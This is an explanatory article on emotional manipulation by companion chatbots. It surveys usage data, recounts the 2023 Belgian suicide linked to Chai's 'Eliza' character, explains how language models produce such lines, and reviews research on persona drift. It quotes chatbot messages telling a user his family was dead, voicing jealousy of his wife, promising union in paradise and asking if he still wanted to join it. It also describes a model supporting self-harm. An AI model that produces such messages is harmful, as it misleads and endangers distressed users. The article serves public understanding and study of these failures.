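# Emotional manipulation by companion chatbots and the harm to vulnerable users

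## Companion chatbots and the meaning of emotional manipulation

A companion chatbot is a chatbot designed or used to simulate an ongoing personal relationship, such as a friendship or a romance. It answers at any hour, in the voice of a particular personality, and often with details the user mentioned weeks before. Many users find this pleasant or comforting. Some have also been told that their spouse does not love them, that their family is dead, or that they must not leave, in messages that read like a possessive partner's. Researchers, courts and regulators have been arguing since about 2023 over whether such messages amount to emotional manipulation and how they affect people who are already lonely or unwell.

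### The apps and the people who use them

Replika is the oldest of the well-known companion apps. Luka, a San Francisco company, released it in November 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Each user gets one companion, which is a friend in the free version; paying subscribers can make it a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Luka's user count passed 40 million in 2025. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers opened to the public in September 2022, lets users create and publish their own chatbot personalities, many based on celebrities or fictional characters. Chai, released in 2021, also lets users swipe through a feed of user-made personalities. A Belgian user died by suicide in 2023, and his widow blamed his conversations on the app. In July 2025, xAI added animated companions to its Grok app, including Ani, a flirtatious anime-style woman.

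Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). On 2 December it named a winning bidder for its consumer platform, which is to keep running under new owners (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that the company holds data on an estimated 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors. Many of these users may have stopped using the service, and the company has barred under-18s from chatting with its characters since November 2025.

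People can use a general chatbot as a companion without a special app. ChatGPT can draft a cover letter, but it will also respond to someone who can't sleep at two in the morning, and a user who wants more than an assistant can give it a name and tell it how to behave. General chatbots also have most of the users. About 49% of US adults now use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

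The most detailed recent figures on companionship come from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. It classifies 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", but its definition is broad. It includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, one of which was to amuse or entertain themselves. Of these companion users, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of all adult internet users. The detailed questions went to 1,000 companion users in May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.68 points (Rainie and Husser, 2026, methodology).

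Among those companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI. The question covered use for any purpose, so these figures don't show which chatbot people confided in. Some 28% had given a chatbot instructions on how to treat them, and 19% had given it a name. While 31% called the chatbot a friend, 53% said it was not one, and 15% chose "more complicated than that". If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

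Younger people in other countries report similar habits. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Around 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so the survey doesn't suggest that this generation lacks human friends.

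### How the software produces a reply

Every such product is built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. No step checks whether a statement in the reply, such as one about the user's husband, is true.

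The chatbot's reply therefore depends heavily on the text the model receives, and the user typed only part of that text. When a user writes "I'm home", the app places other text before those words. This usually includes a system prompt, which the user normally does not see and which sets out the model's role and behavior. On a companion app, the system prompt typically includes or accompanies written instructions for a character, a named personality that the chatbot plays and that another user often created. The instructions might describe a teasing girlfriend who hates to be ignored. The app then adds the recent conversation and perhaps some stored notes about the user.

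All of this has to fit into the context window, the text a model can process at one time. When a conversation outgrows the window, the app has to drop or summarise the older parts. The window may then still contain last night's declarations of love but not the user's remark in the first week that this was only a game, or that they had recently been in hospital.

Developers can also change the model itself. Fine-tuning trains a general language model further on selected text or feedback, such as thousands of romantic dialogues, and its effects carry over into every conversation. Many developers also use a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies by how well it predicts they will meet a goal the developer has chosen. The goal might be that human raters would find the reply helpful, or it might be engagement, meaning measured use of the app, such as messages sent, time spent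 or return visits. The developer can use the scores during fine-tuning, or can have the chatbot generate several replies to each message and send only the highest-scoring one.

A possessive message can therefore appear because a company asked for it in a system prompt, a stranger wrote it into a character, the training text made it likely, or a reward model scored it highly. In some of these cases, nobody intended the message to be possessive.

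### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

That difference is central to the main dispute about the word "manipulation". On the view closest to everyday speech, manipulation requires someone who intends it. A song can make a listener cry, and a newborn's crying can keep a parent home from a party, but nobody accuses the song or the baby of manipulating anyone. On this view, influence is manipulative when someone aims to move another person by means that person would object to if they noticed them. This has the advantage of tying manipulation to blame. A chatbot's message is then manipulative only if the program itself has such an aim, which is very hard to establish, or if a person behind it does, such as a designer who wrote an instruction to keep users from logging off. Otherwise, the message may still be cruel or harmful without being manipulative.

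On the rival view, an output is manipulative because of how it works on a person, or because of what the system was optimised to do. Defenders of this view can point out that people often manipulate without a plan. A husband who sulks whenever his wife sees her friends may sincerely believe that he is just sad, but his sulking still keeps her at home. Selection can also produce manipulation that nobody intended. Certain orchids look and smell like female wasps because flowers that attracted more male wasps, which pollinate them while trying to mate, left more offspring. Similarly, if a company keeps whichever replies bring users back, and guilt brings users back, then guilt-inducing replies will become more common even if nobody at the company asked for them.

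Describing a chatbot as emotionally manipulative does not require claiming that it feels or plans anything. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's observable behaviour from the capacities that may underlie it. They argue that behaviour can justify "as-if" descriptions in terms of goals or memory, but that claims about real intentions or consciousness need their own evidence. Researchers can therefore say that a chatbot's replies work as if to keep a user from leaving, and test that claim, without taking a position on whether the chatbot is conscious.

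The effects-based view risks being too broad, since novelists and charity appeals also work on people's feelings. From here on, emotional manipulation therefore means influence that works through guilt, fear, jealousy or similar pressure and bypasses a person's own judgement, whether or not anyone intended it. The condition about judgement does the most to narrow the definition. A rough test is whether the person would still feel the pressure after looking at it clearly. For example, a character might say it will sit alone in the dark until the user returns. The message depends on the user picturing someone waiting, but the model normally does no computation for that conversation between messages, so there is no wait to feel guilty about.

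Intention still matters for blame and often for the law, and it calls for a different kind of evidence. Showing that a company meant to manipulate its users requires internal documents or the instructions its staff wrote. Evidence of what a system was optimised for comes from its training goals and records, and only a study of people can show how a message affects them. Evidence for one of these claims does not by itself establish the others.

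### Comfort, persuasion and role-play

Much emotional talk from a chatbot is not manipulation. "That sounds like an awful day" appeals to feeling but does not change the user's choices. Even forceful persuasion can be legitimate. A reply that urges someone with chest pain to call an ambulance uses fear, but the fear fits the danger, and the user can examine the reason for it.

Role-play is a harder case. An adult who asks a chatbot to play a jealous vampire has no grounds for complaint when it acts jealous, and reminders every few lines that the character isn't real would defeat the purpose. But the user has agreed only to a story. That consent becomes weaker when the character's jealousy turns from rivals in the plot to the user's actual wife, or when the user tries to stop and the character keeps pleading. It no longer applies if the user stops seeing the story as fiction, which can happen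 gradually over months of daily conversation and may not be visible in any single message. Someone who chose a "possessive boyfriend" character for fun and now hides their friendships from it is in a grey area, because it isn't clear that their original consent covers what came later.

The messages at issue fall into four broad kinds. The examples are invented.

- Projected jealousy: statements that the chatbot resents or competes with the people in a user's life, as in "You never write to me the way you write to her." The term describes the text and makes no claim that anything is jealous.
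- False or hostile claims about loved ones, as in "Your brother only calls when he needs money." The extreme version is false news that a relative has died.
- Guilt or pressure at parting, as in "You're going already? But I waited all day." Researchers at Harvard Business School have measured this kind by studying how companion apps respond to goodbyes.
- Claims of an exclusive or eternal bond, as in "Nobody will ever know you as I do, and nothing can part us."

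These statements are not equally serious. A promise of eternal love is common in romantic fiction and may be just what a user asked for, but it is hard to think of a user who would benefit from a false report of a child's death. The statements also differ in how easily a user can check them. A user can find out by phone whether a brother is alive, but has no comparable way to disprove the claim that only the chatbot understands them.

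Most people who use chatbots socially don't report the harsher kinds of manipulation. In the Elon survey, 27% of companion users said their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, 6% that it at times discourages them from talking to other people, and 4% that it at times hurts their feelings. These are users' impressions, mostly from people who use general assistants, so they are weak evidence of what happens on Chai or Character.AI.

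### Why the words have force

A chatbot's message about waiting in the dark can make people feel guilty because they don't respond to chatbots as they do to calculators. This was clear long before language models. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords, swapped the pronouns and put the result into a template. If a user complained about their mother, ELIZA might ask them to say more about their family, though it had no knowledge of what a mother is. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

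The tendency to read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify has since become known as the ELIZA effect. Scholars disagree about how far it explains reactions to current systems. Freire and colleagues discuss the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who point out that the impression of talking to somebody soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with a modern language model, so it might no longer be a mere mistake. Freire and colleagues reply that modern models also lose accuracy in long conversations, and that consistency wouldn't prove understanding anyway. Better performance could just strengthen the effect. They add that people may respond this way even when they know they are talking to a computer, and that designers can encourage the response with names, voices, emotional language and the word "I".

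The Elon survey provides some support for this. In it, 36% of companion users agreed that AI cares about their well-being. One respondent wrote that AI does not care about them, but "is good at making me feel like it does".

The force of such a feeling depends on the person and the moment. A vulnerable user is someone whose age, isolation, distress or mental illness makes manipulation more likely to succeed or to do damage. Most of these circumstances can change. A man who enjoys a jealous character as a joke may read the same lines very differently after a divorce, and a check at sign-up would not have identified him as vulnerable. Using a companion also doesn't by itself show that someone is vulnerable. Gault reports that in the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to the chatbot,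 the chatbot had affected their social lives, or something else had caused both.

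## The death of a Belgian user of the Chai app in 2023

Almost all public knowledge of this case comes from one article in the Belgian newspaper La Libre, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), published on 28 March. It reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversation with Eliza, a character on the Chai app. The newspaper interviewed his widow for about two hours and had access to the conversations, which his family had found on his computer and phone after his death. It called the couple Pierre and Claire to protect their two young children. Claire would not give the date of his death, but she had been a widow for only a few weeks, so the conversations probably began around the start of 2023.

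The family reached the newspaper through Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches AI ethics at Vlerick Business School. Claire's father had seen her on Flemish television calling for more accountability from technology companies, and he wrote to her about his son-in-law. De Ketelaere sat in on the interview, gave La Libre her interpretation of the chats and later helped file a complaint against the app's developer, Chai Research. Several of the sources on the case are therefore not independent of one another.

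### Two years of worry and six weeks of conversation

By Claire's account, all was well until about two years before. Pierre worked as a researcher in the health sector, and his employer had encouraged him to start a doctorate. His enthusiasm faded, his latest publication disappointed him, and he put the thesis aside. He began to read about climate change, as thoroughly as he did everything. He always had at hand *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on how economic growth could exhaust the planet's resources. Claire said the subject became an obsession. He withdrew from the family into his reading, lost faith in any human solution and placed his hopes in technology and AI. He also became very religious.

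Claire had been worried about Pierre well before he began talking to Eliza. A year earlier, during a difficult period, she had pushed him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe treatment and, as Claire remembered it, called him "an original" (roughly, an eccentric). Pierre also saw another psychiatrist from time to time.

When he started using Chai, he told Claire that Eliza was just a chatbot from an American start-up and that she shouldn't worry. At first she paid little attention. But as the days passed, he typed more and more frantically on his phone or laptop, and eventually he seemed to have time for nothing else. She later compared Eliza to a drug he took refuge in morning and evening and could no longer do without.

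This sounds like emotional dependence, in which a user relies on a chatbot in place of other support and finds it hard to cut back. But the description comes from his widow after his death, and no clinician has published an assessment of him. His isolation is also hard to attribute to the app, because he began withdrawing from his family long before he used it.

### The messages La Libre printed

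The early conversations were about overpopulation, the limits of growth and what technology could do about them. La Libre, summarizing six weeks of conversation, reported that Eliza almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning, made him feel valued, never contradicted him and even seemed to push him deeper into his worries. The newspaper quoted only a few lines word for word, three of which have since appeared in most accounts of the case.

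When Pierre was worrying about what would become of his wife and children, Eliza replied, "They are dead." A language model can write this without any information about the family. Pierre could have known it was false, since Claire was close enough to watch him type. The article doesn't make clear whether he took it literally or as part of a shared fantasy about a ruined future.

Pierre also asked the chatbot whether he loved Claire more than Eliza, and it answered, "I feel that you love me more than her." This resembles projected jealousy, although the reply expresses no resentment of Claire and Pierre had raised the subject himself. A little later Eliza wrote that it would stay with him "forever" and that "We will live together, as one person, in paradise."

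The rest of the conversation made these lines dangerous. Claire said that it turned mystical at some point, and that Pierre proposed to sacrifice himself if Eliza would agree to look after the planet and save humanity through AI. He was religious, had stopped expecting people to solve the climate crisis, and was already suicidal. He could take a promise of life together in paradise to mean that death would bring him closer to Eliza.

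La Libre also printed what it described as the last exchange. Eliza asked why, if he wanted to die, he had not done it sooner, and Pierre said he had probably not been ready. It asked whether he had been suicidal before, and he said he had been once, after a Bible verse that he took as a sign from Eliza. It asked whether he still wanted to join it, and he said yes. He asked for a hug, and Eliza agreed. Nothing in the printed exchange directs him to a doctor, a helpline or his wife.

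De Ketelaere described the conversations further in an interview that La Libre published the same day, *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023). She said the first exchanges were fairly standard. Later ones included casual remarks such as "Work sucks", and Eliza told Pierre that he had to separate his mind from his body. When the word suicide came up, she said, the conversation carried on as though nothing had happened.

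### How much outsiders can check

The quoted messages are the firmest evidence. La Libre read them in the saved conversations, and Chai's founders did not dispute them in their statements to the press that week. The messages support the claim that the chatbot failed to discourage a man who had told it he wanted to die. Whether it encouraged him depends more on interpretation. The chatbot does not tell Pierre to kill himself in any of the printed messages, but it asks why he hasn't acted sooner and then whether he still wants to "join" it, which is close enough that many readers have called it encouragement.

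Claire believed that without Eliza her husband would still be alive. She knew him better than any outsider did and had watched the six weeks from close by, but nobody could observe what would have happened without the chatbot. La Libre reported that the psychiatrist whom Pierre saw from time to time had the same feeling and was very shocked by the death. It did not name or quote this psychiatrist, so readers don't know the reasons for the opinion. *We will live as one in heaven*, an English-language report by the Belgian news agency Belga, stated flatly that the psychiatrist who treated him shares the widow's view. A reader could easily confuse this doctor with the one who had sent Pierre home a year earlier.

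Another Belgian journalist, Tim Verheyden of the Flemish broadcaster VRT, criticised the coverage a week later in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* (2023). VRT and the magazine *Knack* had known of the death for weeks. Before a planned interview with Claire, VRT asked the expert acting for the family whether Pierre had had psychological problems before he found Eliza, whether he might have been psychotic and whether he was taking medication that could affect his behaviour. The expert replied that such questions were intrusive and sensational, and that the purpose was to discuss how to prevent another death. VRT did not take part in the interview.

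A grieving family has good reasons to refuse those questions, but the answers matter a great deal for judging the chatbot's part. La Libre's article partly answers them by mentioning the emergency visit and the second psychiatrist, and De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) mentions a history of psychological difficulties, but neither gives a diagnosis. Verheyden concluded that the published excerpt shows at most that the chatbot did not stop Pierre. That is a little too generous to the chatbot, which had asked Pierre about joining it. But Verheyden was right that the newspaper had printed only a very small part of six weeks of conversation.

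The full logs, which remain unpublished, would show who first mentioned paradise, how often Eliza brought up death unprompted, and whether it ever told Pierre to seek help. Newspapers tend to print the most alarming lines, so the published excerpts cannot show how typical those lines were. Even the full logs would not show what he would have done without the app, a difficulty in nearly every case of this kind.

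It is also unclear which Eliza he was talking to. Chai's default character had that name, but Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) found that searching for "Eliza" in the app brought up several other user-made characters with different personalities. The company presumably wrote the default character's instructions, but if Pierre used one of the others, its instructions may have come from a stranger. None of the press reports reproduces the instructions, so there is no public evidence that anybody told this character to be jealous or to speak of death.

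De Ketelaere thought at first that there was more human involvement than that. Because some replies sounded so casual, she told Lovens that someone was having fun with Pierre through the chatbot. She also said she had learned from the developers' online discussions that they could not type replies in real time, though they could load in samples of human dialogue. She placed all this in "the dark web", but anyone could download the app from Apple or Google. A model trained on human conversation produces phrases like "Work sucks" by itself, so they are weak evidence that a person was writing the replies.

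She also called it a lie when Eliza told Pierre that it remembered an earlier discussion. But according to the complaint she co-wrote a few weeks later, Chai's characters do retain information from previous conversations, so Eliza's claim may have been true in a limited sense.

### Errors in later accounts

Chai built its chatbots by fine-tuning GPT-J, a free, openly available language model from the research group EleutherAI. Many people still mistakenly remember the death as caused by ChatGPT, which belongs to OpenAI, a company that had no part in the app. Several developers use the letters GPT, which refer to a general type of language model.

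La Libre itself contributed to the confusion by referring to "ChatGPT technology" in the introduction to its main article, although its interview with De Ketelaere correctly named GPT-J. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) makes the same error in its headline but names the right model in its text. The OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, names GPT-J in its summary but refers to a "ChatGPT-based chatbot" when explaining its classification. Vice otherwise described the system well but called GPT-J an alternative to GPT-4, which came out almost two years later. The character shares a name with Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA of 1966 but has no technical connection to it.

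Some differences between the accounts come only from translation. In most English accounts, Eliza promises a life together "in paradise", while in Belga's it is "in heaven". The French word *paradis* can mean either, so both phrases translate the same sentence.

Other changes alter the meaning by making the chatbot look more like the instigator. In La Libre's article, Pierre brings up the idea of sacrificing himself, but in the Inquirer's *Belgian man’s conversations with chatbot lead to suicide* the chatbot suggests it. The Markup's *In AI We (Don’t) Trust* presents the line about paradise as Eliza's answer when Pierre expressed suicidal thoughts, while La Libre places it shortly after the remark about Claire and doesn't tie it to any such message. A summary under the headline of Landymore's *Widow Says Man Died by Suicide After Talking to AI Chatbot* has Eliza repeatedly urging him to kill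 himself, which goes beyond anything La Libre printed. The published text doesn't support these versions, though the unpublished logs might.

### Chai's response and the press tests

De Standaard reported that Chai Research had a handful of staff at the time, while its co-founder William Beauchamp told Vice that the app had five million users. The company's main immediate measure was to display a warning when a user mentioned suicide. The Markup gives its text as "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help." Beauchamp compared the warning to notices on Twitter and Instagram, and said that the team had "worked around the clock" on it from the moment they heard about the death.

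The other co-founder, Thomas Rialan, told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model for the tragedy, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. Chai had trained its model on user feedback, with methods that favoured replies likely to keep people chatting. Rialan's remark is good evidence of the company's general aim. It does not show that anyone there wanted Eliza to compete with a user's wife, and he did not say that the optimisation had caused the death.

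De Standaard had tested the app shortly before the warning appeared. Its reporters created a character called Shirley instead of using Eliza, posed as a depressed person and told it about their negative feelings. Shirley tried to cheer them up a few times. Moments later it suggested that they quit their job, then that they become a criminal and kill someone, and finally that they kill themselves. When they asked whether it really thought they should, it told them to go ahead if they wanted to die. The conversation set off no alarm, and the app never suggested contacting a support service. It kept encouraging them to subscribe for 14 euros a month, because free users could send only 70 messages a day.

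The reporters sent Rialan a screenshot of one such reply at the end of the week before La Libre's article. He answered that the bots "are meant to be friends" and that the company had never intended to harm anyone. A few days later he sent them a screenshot of the new warning, which he said had been running since Monday, apparently 27 March, the day before the story broke. Chai was therefore already answering journalists' questions when it added the warning, and it isn't clear whether news of Pierre's death or the screenshot of Shirley reached the company first.

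Beauchamp supplied a picture of the feature at work, in which a user asks a character named Emiko what it thinks of suicide. Emiko replies that it's "pretty bad if you ask me", and a suicide hotline appears with the answer. But the app still gave out very harmful information about suicide when Vice tested it after the change. Vice's article says near the top that the app needed "very little prompting", but further down it says that the tester had explicitly asked for help with dying. The second description makes the result less surprising, though no less serious, since a suicidal user might well ask for that.

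Both tests were small and run by reporters looking for failures, so they can't show how often an ordinary user would receive such replies. They also can't show what Eliza wrote to Pierre. They do show that the problem was not limited to one character and that the warning had not fixed it. The warning appeared beneath the chat and did not change the model's reply, so a user could see a helpline and harmful advice on the same screen. Three years later, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages.

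### The Belgian government, the complaints and the investigation

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, had spoken with the family the week before the story appeared. La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023) reported him as saying that it was essential to identify who might be responsible, and that publishers of content could not use technology to escape their own responsibility. He set up a working group to examine the European Union's draft AI Act and propose changes, including a higher risk level for certain applications. According to The Brussels Times, Michel spoke of the dangers of using ChatGPT rather than Chai, which is unlikely to have helped the public understand which product was involved.

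De Ketelaere also wanted the EU to place chatbots in a higher risk category. But the AI Act was years from taking effect, so she and Pierre Dewitte, a legal researcher at KU Leuven, turned to laws that already applied. Their first complaint, *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023), went to the Belgian Data Protection Authority and is dated 15 April 2023. The Safe AI Companion Collective (SAICC), the group behind both complaints, emailed the second, *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (SAICC, 2023), to the economy ministry's consumer contact point on 3 June. The Belgian press reported the complaints in August 2023, so some accounts give that month as the date of filing.

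The data protection complaint contains one of the more detailed public descriptions of how the app worked at the time. A user who made a character could give it a name, an opening message and a "memory", which set its style of speech and its attitude towards the person chatting with it. Another text described the scene or gave a sample conversation. The app apparently sent these settings to the model with every message. Chai also published a ranking of the most popular characters by engagement and average conversation length, which gave creators a reason to make characters that people found hard to leave. The complainants conceded that they could not fully observe how the app worked because its code was not public.

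Their legal argument was mostly about personal data. They wrote that Chai's privacy policy did not mention processing what users told the chatbots, even though these conversations could reveal who a user was. They asked the authority's inspectors to find out what the company collected and why. Dewitte explains in *The risks of AI companion chatbots* that the group chose Chai over other providers because the company left part of the work of keeping its chatbots safe to outside creators and rewarded them for engagement. He also quotes Beauchamp as writing on Reddit that the company had "not thought about" privacy.

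The complaint to the ministry relied on product safety law, which requires producers to sell only products that are reasonably safe in foreseeable use. It argued that Chai advertised its chatbots as friends without adequate warning of what they might write, and that minors of any age could use an app supposedly reserved for people aged 17 and over. This complaint does mention the death and says the chatbot contributed to it, but it cites press reports for this, so it does not independently confirm La Libre's account.

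In December 2024, The Washington Post's *AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide* reported that Belgian authorities had opened an investigation into Chai Research that July, after a complaint by Dewitte. The article wrongly describes Pierre as Dutch and does not name the investigating authority. It was most likely the Data Protection Authority, because Dewitte had filed the complaint there in his own name. Chai did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

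The Data Protection Authority may have acted on the complaint against Chai. According to a law firm's summary of the authority's work, act legal's *Belgian DPA annual report 2025*, the authority investigated a mobile conversation app that uses large language models and persuaded an American company to make privacy changes and appoint a permanent representative in the EU. The description fits Chai well, since the complainants had pointed out that the company had no relevant establishment in the EU. But the connection is an inference, because the summary does not name the company and the authority's own announcement of the report, *The Belgian DPA publishes its Annual Report 2025* (2026), does not mention the case. As of December 2026, there is no known public decision against Chai from the Data Protection Authority, and no known result of the complaint to the economy ministry.

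## How a language model comes to write jealousy and false news about a family

Eliza's instructions and most of its messages are unpublished, so nobody outside Chai Research can say exactly why it told Pierre that his wife and children were dead. But the general process is well understood. A language model continues the text it is given, and a death in the family is an ordinary way to continue a text that reads like a love story set at the end of the world.

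### From a question to "They are dead"

Suppose a user has spent several evenings in an apocalyptic romance with a character named Mara. Her instructions describe her as the last survivor of a burned city, devoted to the user. He then types, "What will become of my wife and the kids?" The app joins Mara's instructions, the recent conversation and his question into one document that ends where Mara's answer should begin.

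Suppose the model gives "They" a 50% chance of coming first, while "I", "We" and all other openings share the rest. The software draws a word at random according to these probabilities and gets "They". On the second run, "are" has a 60% chance, and the software draws it. The middle column below shows the probabilities from the third run. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Word after "They are" | Probability given the story alone | Probability if the user also wrote that his wife is asleep upstairs |
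|---|---|---|
| dead | 30% | 2% |
| gone | 25% | 3% |
| safe | 20% | 45% |
| waiting | 5% | 10% |
| all other words | 20% | 40% |

The chance that Mara's answer begins "They are dead" is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 9%. If a user raises the subject ten times and the chance stays the same each time, the probability that he gets this answer at least once is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%.

The right-hand column shows how much the probabilities depend on the text. The family is alive in both cases, and the model looks nothing up in either. The only difference from the middle column is a sentence about a sleeping wife. If the app drops that sentence because the conversation has become too long for the context window, the probabilities move back towards those in the middle column.

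Developers can adjust how randomly the model picks words with a setting called temperature. A low temperature favours the most likely words even more strongly, and a high one gives unlikely words a better chance. Lowering the temperature wouldn't make the output safer here, because "dead" is the most likely word in the middle column and would appear more often.

A model with no information about the family can answer "I don't know", but only if those words are likely at that point in the conversation. They are unlikely when the model is writing as the heroine of a doomed romance, because such characters seldom say that they lack information. Developers of general assistants train their models to say "I don't know", which is one reason an ordinary assistant usually replies differently to the same question.

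Once the software has drawn "They are dead", the sentence becomes part of the document for the next turn. If the user asks how they died, the most likely continuation is a detailed account of a fire or a sickness. Mara would have to contradict herself to take the news back, and characters in stories rarely do that without a reason, so a single random draw can be treated as fact for the rest of the conversation.

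### Training on novels

The probability that the model writes "dead" in such a scene depends partly on the text it learned from. In March 2023, the month the Belgian case became public, Chai staff and several collaborators described their training methods in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). They started with GPT-J and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature, using the standard method. The model predicts each next word of a passage, and the training software adjusts the model to make the word the author wrote slightly more probable. After millions of such adjustments, the model's replies sound more like the books.

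They explained that standard conversation data had led to "bland and uninteresting responses", while novels, including the dialogue and screenplay in them, gave more captivating ones. They reported no figures for this comparison. But in another of their experiments, conversations with Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J that other developers had fine-tuned on dialogue, were on average about 16% longer than those with their own model. Dialogue data evidently doesn't have to be dull, so the problem may have been the particular conversations Chai had tried.

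A footnote identifies the literary model as Lit-6B. Its developer, hakurei, writes in *Lit-6B* that it was trained on two gigabytes of light novels (a popular Japanese form of short novel), erotica and annotated literature to generate "novel-like fictional text". GPT-J's model card, *GPT-J-6B*, warns that the model might generate harmful or offensive text and was not intended for deployment without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation. Chai did fine-tune it, but fine-tuning on light novels and erotica improves a model's storytelling without specifically making it safer for someone in distress.

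Novels are full of jealous lovers, dead relatives and promises of eternity because stories need conflict. If a mistress is happy for a married man to spend the evening with his wife, the scene has no conflict. What these characters say does no harm in a novel, where one invented person is speaking to another. After fine-tuning, the model produces similar lines in a chat, where they are addressed to a real person and may be about his actual wife. The chat also has no narrator or book cover to show that the lines are invented.

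All three of Eliza's best-known statements to Pierre would fit in a paperback romance. It is reasonable to infer, but not established, that training on fiction made them more likely. Irvine and colleagues measured how long people chatted and whether they came back, but did not count jealous or false statements. They were also comparing several versions of the system on different groups of users, so it isn't known which version Pierre was using. GPT-J's original training text contained many books, so the model could have written such lines without further training on fiction. Pierre's own messages about a ruined planet and sacrifice also made up much of the text the model was continuing.

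Researchers with the saved conversations could test part of this, because GPT-J and Lit-6B are both public. They could feed the conversations to each model and compare the probabilities of "They are dead" at the point where it appeared. If Pierre's version of the app ran on Lit-6B or something close to it, the comparison would show how much the novels affected that sentence.

### How one jealous line leads to more

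The same process makes jealousy persist. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each reply from a romantic character has a 5% chance of containing a jealous remark, or about one remark in every twenty replies. Once the first remark is in the conversation, the document is a story about a jealous lover, and the chance for each later reply might rise to 20%. The next twenty replies would then contain about four jealous remarks, each adding to the evidence that the character talks this way.

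Holtzman and colleagues measured an extreme form of this effect in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020). They found that each time a language model repeated a phrase, it became more likely to repeat it again. Modern systems seldom get stuck on a single sentence, but they can keep expressing the same attitude in different words.

The user's answers also affect what the model writes next. If he writes, "Of course I care about you more than her", he confirms that the chatbot is competing with her for his affection. If he objects, the conversation now contains a lovers' quarrel, which the model will most likely continue. Changing the subject works better, though the earlier remarks stay in the model's input until the app drops or summarises them.

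Researchers use "drift" to mean a gradual change in a model's character or behaviour over a conversation. One cause is that the dialogue can outweigh the character description as it grows. An app may send a 300-word description with every message, but after an hour the model also receives thousands of words of dialogue. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, found that popular chat models departed significantly from their assigned instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

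Models also tend to stick with early mistakes. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) gave models the same tasks either all at once or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information arrived in pieces, and the models tended to guess too early and then rely on their wrong guesses. The tasks were things like writing code and solving maths problems, not emotional conversations, but a model could plausibly rely on a wrong guess about a user's marriage in the same way.

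In the most relevant study, *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three openly available models play 275 kinds of character, such as a ghost or a consultant, and recorded the models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes on the way to each word. The recordings differed mainly in how far the character was from the helpful assistant that developers train these models to be. The researchers then used this distance to track the models turn by turn in simulated conversations. The models stayed close to the assistant when discussing coding, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

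In one example, a simulated user described their distress to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The model gradually began replying like a romantic partner, though no one had asked it to play one. When the user hinted at self-harm, the model enthusiastically supported the idea.

Another language model played the users in this study, and the three models tested were well behind the best systems of 2026, so the results don't show how often such things happen to people now. The study also measured drift away from the assistant character. Companion apps deliberately start with characters far from the assistant, and these can drift in other directions, including towards being milder than their instructions. The finding that emotional conversation can itself change the character a model plays still applies to these apps.

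Only a few users talk for long enough to see much drift. Irvine and colleagues counted 531,044 conversations on Chai on 25 October 2022, and half had ten messages or fewer. About 1.2% (roughly 6,400) ran to more than 500 messages, and 0.1% (roughly 530) to more than 5,000. Six weeks of intense conversation like Pierre's would probably put a user in this small group. A ten-message safety test would match the typical conversation but miss all of these long ones.

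### Bing's chatbot and the journalist's marriage

The best-known case of drift predates the research on it. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for The New York Times, had early access to the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing and talked with it for about two hours on the evening of 14 February 2023. He asked about its rules, then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a personality that people hide, and asked what the chatbot's shadow self might be like. Later, the chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him.

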